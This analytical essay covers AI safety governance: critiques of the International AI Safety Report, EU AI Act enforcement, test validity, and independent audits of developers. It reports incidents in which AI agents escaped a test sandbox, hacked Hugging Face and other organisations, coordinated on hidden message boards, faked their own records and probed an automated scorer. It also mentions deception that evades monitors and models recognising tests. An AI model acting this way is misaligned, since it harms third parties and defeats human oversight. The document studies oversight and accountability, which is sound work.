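*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) says the British-led project achieved a lot quickly, but that Britain designed it with a narrow scope, few stakeholders and a short mandate. The mandate has since grown, and the 2026 edition's reviewers also included groups from Africa and Asia, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies. But the panel still draws its countries from those Britain invited to Bletchley Park, about one in seven members of the United Nations, and the project's scope has narrowed.

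Critics of the AI safety community could also object that the report relies on a small circle of people. Several writers work at organisations that specialise in advanced AI and its dangers, such as Apollo Research and Forethought. The team could reply that Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have both criticised regulation based on speculative risks. Stephen Casper, who argued against waiting for better evidence, wrote for the report alongside Bommasani, who had signed the *Science* article on evidence-based policy. The section on losing control of AI also includes the views of both experts who dismiss the danger and experts who fear it. This range makes it unlikely that one faction dictated the text, though it is weaker evidence of who chose the questions.

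Some of the same people also worked on other documents that officials might take for separate confirmation. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a complement to the AI Safety Report. Bengio and three of the report's senior advisers sat on the Consensus's steering committee, and two of its three lead writers had worked on the report. The Consensus also gave industry a larger role than the report did. The head of the Frontier Model Forum was on the steering committee, and employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta contributed. If both documents call for more uplift studies, the second adds some support, but considerably less than a separate group of experts would.

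A third criticism concerns how the writers decide what evidence to trust. Bommasani notes that the 2025 edition did not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. The writers used their own judgement of originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views, with no equivalent of GRADE, medicine's formal system for grading evidence. A peer-review requirement would have excluded the developers' system cards and many preprints, leaving the writers with little to say about current models. With a grading system, they could have kept Anthropic's trial and labelled it as weak evidence from an interested party. Grading would also have made it harder to criticise the sample sizes of some studies and not others.

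### A conference as the voice of the field

Bommasani accepts the AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis of what studies have found and where experts already agree. He thinks governments also need a way to build consensus, by bringing experts together to reach agreement they don't yet have. He argues that no institution does this for AI policy and that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, should. More than 16,000 people attended it in 2024, and he thinks policymakers would respect its name. He doesn't want the AI Safety Report to take on the job because it already occupies over a hundred people for many months.

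He proposes three inexpensive trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. They would begin with technical questions that are impeding regulation. For example, European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether computing power is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

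Bommasani expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that the conference already accepts policy papers, and that choosing trustworthy tests is a scientific question. He expects others to object that researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

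Industry influence is a harder problem for the proposal. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies help to fund NeurIPS, send many of its attendees and employ some of its leaders. He thinks the conference can manage their influence much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. Peer review rules work by finding a reviewer with no connection to a paper's authors. But everyone who works for a developer has an interest in whether the law requires an expensive test, and so do many academics who depend on developers for money or computing power. Excluding them all would remove much of the expertise that makes NeurIPS attractive.

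His definition of legitimacy would not reveal this problem either. He calls a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. By that standard, a vote among 16,000 machine-learning researchers would be legitimate even if nobody had consulted the people the models might harm.

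## Developers' own tests as legal evidence in the European Union

Governments can ignore the International AI Safety Report, but the European Union's AI Act gives developers and officials less choice. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, keep records and answer questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. A developer's tests of its own model are therefore evidence of whether the developer has obeyed the law.

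### The duty to test

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this is a risk from a model's high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the European market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

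*Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires the developer to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", attack it to find weaknesses, and document the results. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

Researchers have not agreed which tests are state of the art, so a developer needs some other way to know whether it has done enough. *Article 55* lets the developer follow an approved code of practice, meet a European harmonised standard, or show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission must keep the developer's trade secrets confidential in each case.

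### What the Code requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance, not a substitute for the law, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

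A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will identify risks, how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add as its models improve. The company must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

The company then applies the framework to each model and sends the AI Office a model report. This resembles a system card, but it is written for a regulator, and the public gets a summary at most. In the report, the company must justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe its tests and supply random samples of the test inputs and the model's outputs, so that officials can judge the scoring themselves.

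The Code sets three standards of rigour for these tests. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a mistake in the method. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Testers must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities.

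Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception saves time on minor updates but, like Anthropic's comparison for Claude Opus 4.8, can carry old mistakes forward. The second could apply often if few organisations can do the work.

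Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as a duty under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't mention outside evaluators, so the explicit requirement comes from the Code. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own tests are adequate, and the Commission would have to decide whether to accept that.

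### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments signed up. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts and then the final text, and participants could comment on each draft.

The chairs also met developers in separate workshops. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this privileged access had helped the companies weaken the Code. Other civil society groups objected that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination.

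The organisers can defend the workshops with developers on legal and practical grounds. Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite model developers to take part in drafting, but says only that civil society, academics and others may "support" it. Chairs who had never spoken to developers at length might also have demanded tests that nobody could run. These points explain why the workshops were held, but they don't show that the workshops were fair or answer the objection that companies had too much say.

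The final text only partly addresses the complaint about discrimination. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but these risks are not among the four subjects they must always assess.

Some companies thought the Code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The same month, more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years. The Commission told reluctant developers that the Code was voluntary, that signing would reduce their paperwork, and that those who did not sign would have to show compliance in another way.

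The lobbying monitors complained about who got a hearing, which concerns legitimacy, while Meta complained mainly about what the Code said. Both complaints could be right, so criticism from both sides does not show that the Code struck a fair balance.

### What the Commission can do when it doubts a file

Until August 2026 the Commission had to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

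The Commission can now start by demanding the documents a developer has to keep and any other information needed to judge compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). The request must give a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This makes a model report somewhat more credible than a blog post about the same test, because lying in it could lead to a large fine, though the threat doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

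If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows such testing to investigate a systemic risk, even when nobody suspects the developer of breaking a rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, specifies how much access officials can get. They can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers that run it, and can get at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity, so they can question the model without the developer learning what they asked.

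When the Commission appoints experts for this work, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert they think is unqualified or not independent.

In urgent cases where serious damage is possible, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before it has proved a breach. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. Before imposing a fine, it gives the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer them. The weaker standard for a temporary measure makes sense because waiting could be dangerous and the Commission can reverse its decision.

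Most of these procedural rights belong to the developer, as is normal when a government wants to punish someone, so the formal hearing does little for people who fear harm from the model.

### The scientific panel

The Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and warn it of dangers. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. During that time they may not work for an AI company, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

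The rule against employment applies only during the term of office. The regulation sets no waiting period for former employees, and one member, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Former employees may know better than anyone where a model report is likely to be weak, so excluding them would lose valuable knowledge. Readers can at least look up their declarations.

Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and are now on the panel that supports its enforcement. They know what the drafters meant, but they may be slow to conclude that the Code's tests are the wrong ones.

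If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send the AI Office what the European Commission's *Article 90* calls a "qualified alert". A majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must agree. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter, and the panel cannot force it to act.

The panel also needs the AI Office's help to see confidential evidence. The member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if at least a third of the panel agrees, but the AI Office can refuse the request. If the developer provides the information, only that member and up to two others working on the task may read it. An alert based on confidential test results could require 31 votes even though only three of the voters had seen the results. The others would have to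 judge credibility by proxy, much as legislators do.

### The first months of enforcement

Two sets of incidents tested these arrangements. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had told the Commission before telling the public.

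The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48, however, reports that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their safety tests.

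In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a collaborative German website for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers had traced 14,666 edits on the site to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the site's pages as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported without undue delay.

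The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. This may not have been a new round of requests, since the subjects Virkkunen listed in October match those of August.

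On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. All the companies had answered the August requests by then, and officials were still studying the replies.

Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she thought that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Fines for omitting incidents can't make a developer report one it hasn't noticed. In the DseWiki case, outsiders produced the detailed public count from evidence the agents had left on someone else's website.

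By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It therefore seems to have used only its mildest power in the first four months, and does not appear to have announced an alert from the panel or an evaluation of its own.

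Any proceedings may begin with an argument about whether the Act applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped the test and affected the European market.

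If the Commission is right, it can act after a model escapes but may have no power over the precautions that could have prevented the escape. If the lawyers are right, it may be unable to act even then, unless the developer had broken a duty connected with a model already on sale. Either way, the evidence developers collect before release is hardest to obtain before an escape, when it could help most.

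### What a regulator needs to check a claim

Even when a developer's file is complete, the AI Office still has to decide whether the tests support the developer's conclusion. Two 2026 papers propose ways to make that decision easier, though neither addresses the AI Office directly.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the conference to demand a "claim inventory" from any paper claiming that an advanced model is safe enough. Authors would list each claim, its limits and the material someone would need to check it. They would then put the claim in one of three tiers:

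- **Public:** anyone can get the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and rerun the test. The claim has full support.
- **Controlled:** publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** nobody outside can examine the material, even in confidence. The authors may mention the result as context but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

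The restricted tier is the most useful idea in this scheme for a regulator. A developer might report that an outside team found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, but withhold the test procedure and the level of help that counted as dangerous. Under the scheme, that statement could stay in the file but could not justify a release. Unlike a conference, the AI Office can demand the missing material.

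Vishwarupe and colleagues believe that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce, though they compared types of claim largely by their own assessment, not by counting. They give the example of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report on the model and let outsiders test it, but important sections of its risk report remained redacted, and outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims.

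Rerunning a test shows that the result is stable, but the result may still not mean what the developer says it does. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) addresses this problem in AI systems that judge people, such as one that predicts how long a job applicant will stay. An employer might read a prediction of a short stay as a sign of laziness and reject the applicant. The prediction could be accurate without showing anything about laziness, since people also leave jobs because of bad managers.

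They propose that an institution write a "Validity Case" for each claim it relies on, setting out the claim, the evidence, the assumptions linking the two and the uses the evidence permits. Independent reviewers would examine the case. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the claim, find more evidence or stop relying on the claim. The method suits claims about AI models equally well, because developers also have to draw conclusions from measurements and then make decisions based on those conclusions.

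### Why a 94 percent score may not mean a safe model

Vishwarupe and colleagues give several example claims, including that a model refuses 94 percent of the harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test. Suppose a developer runs a similar test with 500 requests, tries each one once, gets 470 refusals and concludes that the model is safe to release.

Somebody chose the 500 requests, so they are not a random sample of all such requests, and some may have been in the model's training data. Chance is a smaller problem than either of these. If the sample were random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 92 to 96 percent.

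The score also fits two very different models. One gives in to 30 particular requests every time and never to the other 470. The other gives in to any request 6 percent of the time. Both would score about 94 percent. With the second model, a user who sent the same harmful request 20 times, with the same independent chance each time, would get an answer with probability

1 − 0.94^20 = 0.71

or 71 percent. With the first model, repeating one of the 470 requests would achieve nothing. Adding thousands of new requests and trying each once would not tell the two models apart. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that if two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. The developer would have to try each request several times.

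An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose that 40 of the 500 requests were about biological weapons and that 25 of the 30 failures were among them. The model would have refused only 15 of those 40, or 38 percent, but nearly 99 percent of the other requests.

Refusals also may not measure safety. A model can answer a harmful request with nonsense, which an automated scorer may count as dangerous help. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave deceptive answers that no output-based monitor detected. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than it would with real users.

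Finally, the test covers only one way a model can do harm. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents attacked organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. A model could refuse all 500 requests and still launch such an attack if it had internet access and a difficult task.

The result supports only the claim that this version of the model refused 94 percent of these requests when testers tried each one once. To support a claim about release, the developer would need repeated attempts, separate results for each danger, skilled attackers, and tests of the whole product with the tools that customers will have. Even then, the developer could not prove that the model is safe. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can do so for a general-purpose model, because people can use it in an effectively unlimited number of ways. He would instead accept claims that others can audit.

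### Which of these demands the Code already meets

The Code's authors anticipated a good deal of this.

| What a regulator needs | What the Code requires | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim with reasons and limits | A justification for accepting the risk, and the conditions under which it would fail | Largely |
| Results that others can reproduce | Reproducible tests, with samples of inputs and outputs for the AI Office | Partly |
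| Proof that the test measures the danger in question | Internal and external validity, but no separate standard for what a score means | Partly |
| Examination by outsiders | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Partly |
| Weaker claims when outsiders can't see the evidence | No general rule like the restricted tier | No |
| Evidence that the public can check | Summaries at most | No |

As the Code describes it, a model report is already fairly close to a Validity Case. The 94 percent claim should fail under the current Code, because external validity requires evidence about determined users, and a test that tries each request only once provides little. But the developer first judges whether its own test is good enough, and the AI Office has to notice if that judgement is wrong.

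Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to European leaders in November 2026. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to do this, but it would also need staff who can run the tests, and it would have to be willing to request the model as well as the paperwork.

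## Outside assessors who depend on developers for access

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over records, but most outside assessors see only what a developer agrees to show them. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had the same limited access. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an environment meant to isolate them, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July.

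OpenAI then investigated the incident itself and invited outsiders to examine part of it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two reports came out on 26 August, a 37-page one by OpenAI and a 91-page one by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit research organisation.

### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI's staff could draw on the company's logs and systems and on their colleagues. OpenAI also brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Its account begins on 8 May, when an agent in training tried to get round a block on internet access, and ends with the company's response to the attack in late July.

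*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood, covers much less. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. They agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and the quality of its own investigation and planned remedies.

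Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

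The reports agree on which two models took part, on the message board and on the order of events. METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their test, including solutions. METR and Redwood think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. METR and Redwood's explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because an agent that knows how to fool the scorer could pass any task.

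Only OpenAI could report what its staff had known. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using an internal software store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. They came from the company's own report and were outside the questions METR and Redwood had agreed to answer.

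The agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it looks. OpenAI supplied the records that METR and Redwood analysed, and it used their work in its own analysis. Neither group saw OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims.

### What six days of access could establish

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It selected these with a simple text search for agents that used the message board, which left much less room for judgement about what counted as relevant.

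Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. The extra records showed that it was the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. If OpenAI had stopped at two days, as it was entitled to, METR and Redwood would have published either a report containing that mistake or no report.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had left out any transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Other assessors could use the same method, since if a developer withheld transcripts, some messages would have no matching transcript. But the method can't detect anything missing from both the board and the transcripts,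 and OpenAI supplied both. The agents had also gained administrator access to the software store by the time OpenAI copied the board, so they could have altered the board. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Three people could not read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two that took part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan. METR and Redwood caught no outright lies but were not confident that they would have noticed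 one.

Some of the investigators' figures are therefore less precise than they appear. The investigators report that agents successfully faked parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts. An automated search found 96 cases, but the investigators know it missed others, so the true share is probably higher.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators couldn't have spent that on anything else, so it was less of an inducement than a payment would have been. But OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work by limiting how many tokens (short pieces of text) they could use per minute. It raised the limit from 40 million on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

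OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. A statement at the top says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators also changed some emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

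METR had accepted stricter terms than these before. It reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain the gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous uses, and disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post (METR, 2025).

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got only transcripts and interviews, so they could not say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A legislator deciding whether to restrict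 such models would probably want those answers more than any of the seven that OpenAI agreed to.

### What members of Congress did with the reports

Congress was asking questions before either of the August reports existed, so the reports can't have caused its inquiries. Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, signed a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 31 July. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for hearings and a full investigation.

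In its defence, OpenAI cited the METR and Redwood assessment along with its own publications, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar (2026). Casar did not accept this as an answer. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the objection that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". Casar also mentioned the investigators' own warning that their AI-assisted analysis might contain errors, so the limits they had disclosed became a reason to discount OpenAI's use of their work.

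Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, used the same report against the company. On 9 September he opened an investigation with a six-page letter to Altman. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he cites the METR and Redwood findings on how many agents took part and how they coordinated. He also complains that the "auditors" could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

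Hawley's most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. Mother Jones presents this as something he drew from the outside investigation, but METR and Redwood did not examine when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's own account of the alert on 27 June supports the charge better. It shows that some staff knew about the message board and allowed the test to go on, though it doesn't show that senior people understood the danger.

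Other members of Congress focused on access. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* lists those restrictions among his questions to the company. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesman responded to the senators' inquiries by saying that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*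 (2026).

So Hawley relied on the report's findings while objecting to the terms OpenAI had set for producing them. Read strictly, the threshold claim implies that people won't use evidence from a process they think is unfair. Hawley probably used this evidence anyway because any bias from OpenAI's control over access and redaction would have made the report kinder to OpenAI. A reader who suspects such bias can still believe the damaging findings, since they appeared despite it, but would have had little reason to believe a report that cleared OpenAI. An assessor who depends on a developer for access can therefore damage the developer's reputation but will struggle to protect it, even when the developer deserves protecting.

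The use was also undemanding. A senator needs much less evidence to ask 16 questions than to write a rule. Mother Jones doubts that the Senate investigation will lead to meaningful regulation, given how rarely Congress passes any on AI. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

The report reached Congress quickly. METR and Redwood published it four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, and Hawley cited it two weeks later. By comparison, Active Site took six months to publish its laboratory trial after the lab work ended. Investigators who had to fight for each document would have been much slower, so cooperating with OpenAI made the report more salient, even though it also made the report look less independent.

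### A government assessor

Unlike METR, Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it doesn't need a developer's money. It also runs its own tests. It has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber testing, which METR and Redwood cite when they mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. An assessor that runs the test itself has the complete record from the start, so it doesn't have to ask the developer for transcripts or wonder who selected them.

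Public funding means the institute does not rely on developers for money, but it still relies on them for access to their models. Developers give this access voluntarily, and no British law requires them to. This has not always been a handicap, since the institute tested Claude Mythos while the European Commission was still waiting for access. But a developer that disliked the institute's findings could withhold its next model, and the institute could do little about it.

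### Three proposals for independent assessors

Researchers have proposed several ways to make outside assessment more trustworthy. Three papers from 2026 describe proposals in some detail, and each proposal would change a different part of the relationship between assessor and developer.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The inquiry at OpenAI was the second attempt. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for it. The paper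 recommends continuous assessment because a fixed visit misses later changes. It suggests first assessing how developers monitor their agents, what they permit the agents to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, take financial auditing as a model. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, and to give each audit one of four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels, and the lowest level corresponds to the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the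 accountants of American listed companies.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They argue that developers control outside evaluation as it is usually arranged, whether or not they pay for it. Unpaid evaluators depend on an invitation from the developer and may face limits on what they can report, while paid ones have a conflict of interest. They propose that the licensed bodies assess particular uses of AI as well as the models, because the same model may need checking when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

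The table compares these proposals with the terms of the OpenAI inquiry.

| | Choice and payment of assessors | Access | Publication | When evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI inquiry | OpenAI invited them and set the dates; no fee, about $400,000 of free model use | Records that OpenAI supplied; no use of the main model | OpenAI could redact anything not already public | Investigators listed what they could not rule out |
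| Embedded assessment (Charnock and colleagues) | Developer hosts them, on terms agreed beforehand that protect their independence | Similar to that of employees doing comparable work; developer gives reasons for any refusal | Detailed report at least every quarter; developer can redact only sensitive material | Reports state limitations and uncertainties |
| Frontier auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a search for other ways to pay | Deep access to non-public information, depending on the assurance level | Summary or redacted version for the public; full report for the board and sometimes regulators | A low assurance level warns readers |
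| Verification organisations (Kalkar and colleagues) | An oversight body decides who qualifies; payment is separate from the choice of evaluator | Secured by the legal mandate, with protection for trade secrets | Assessors issue favourable and unfavourable findings, with reasons | Findings list what the assessor did not examine and how that limits the conclusion |

All three would let an assessor admit that the evidence was too thin, as METR and Redwood often did, but it matters more whether that admission has any consequences. Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a scheme for conference papers in which a claim that no outsider could examine would not count in favour of releasing a model. A regulator could adopt the same rule for audits. Without such a rule, a developer could receive a report full of "we cannot rule out" and still truthfully announce that its model had been independently assessed.

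Charnock and colleagues go furthest in setting out how developers should respond to bad findings. They would have the developer name a senior employee to answer for each finding and publish a plan in response. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nobody dealt with them. But the difficulties they list are mostly developers' concerns, such as the loss of trade secrets, legal trouble and demands on staff time. Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that placing assessors inside companies makes it seem normal to evaluate on the company's terms, and could lead to capture, in which the assessors come to serve the industry they are checking.

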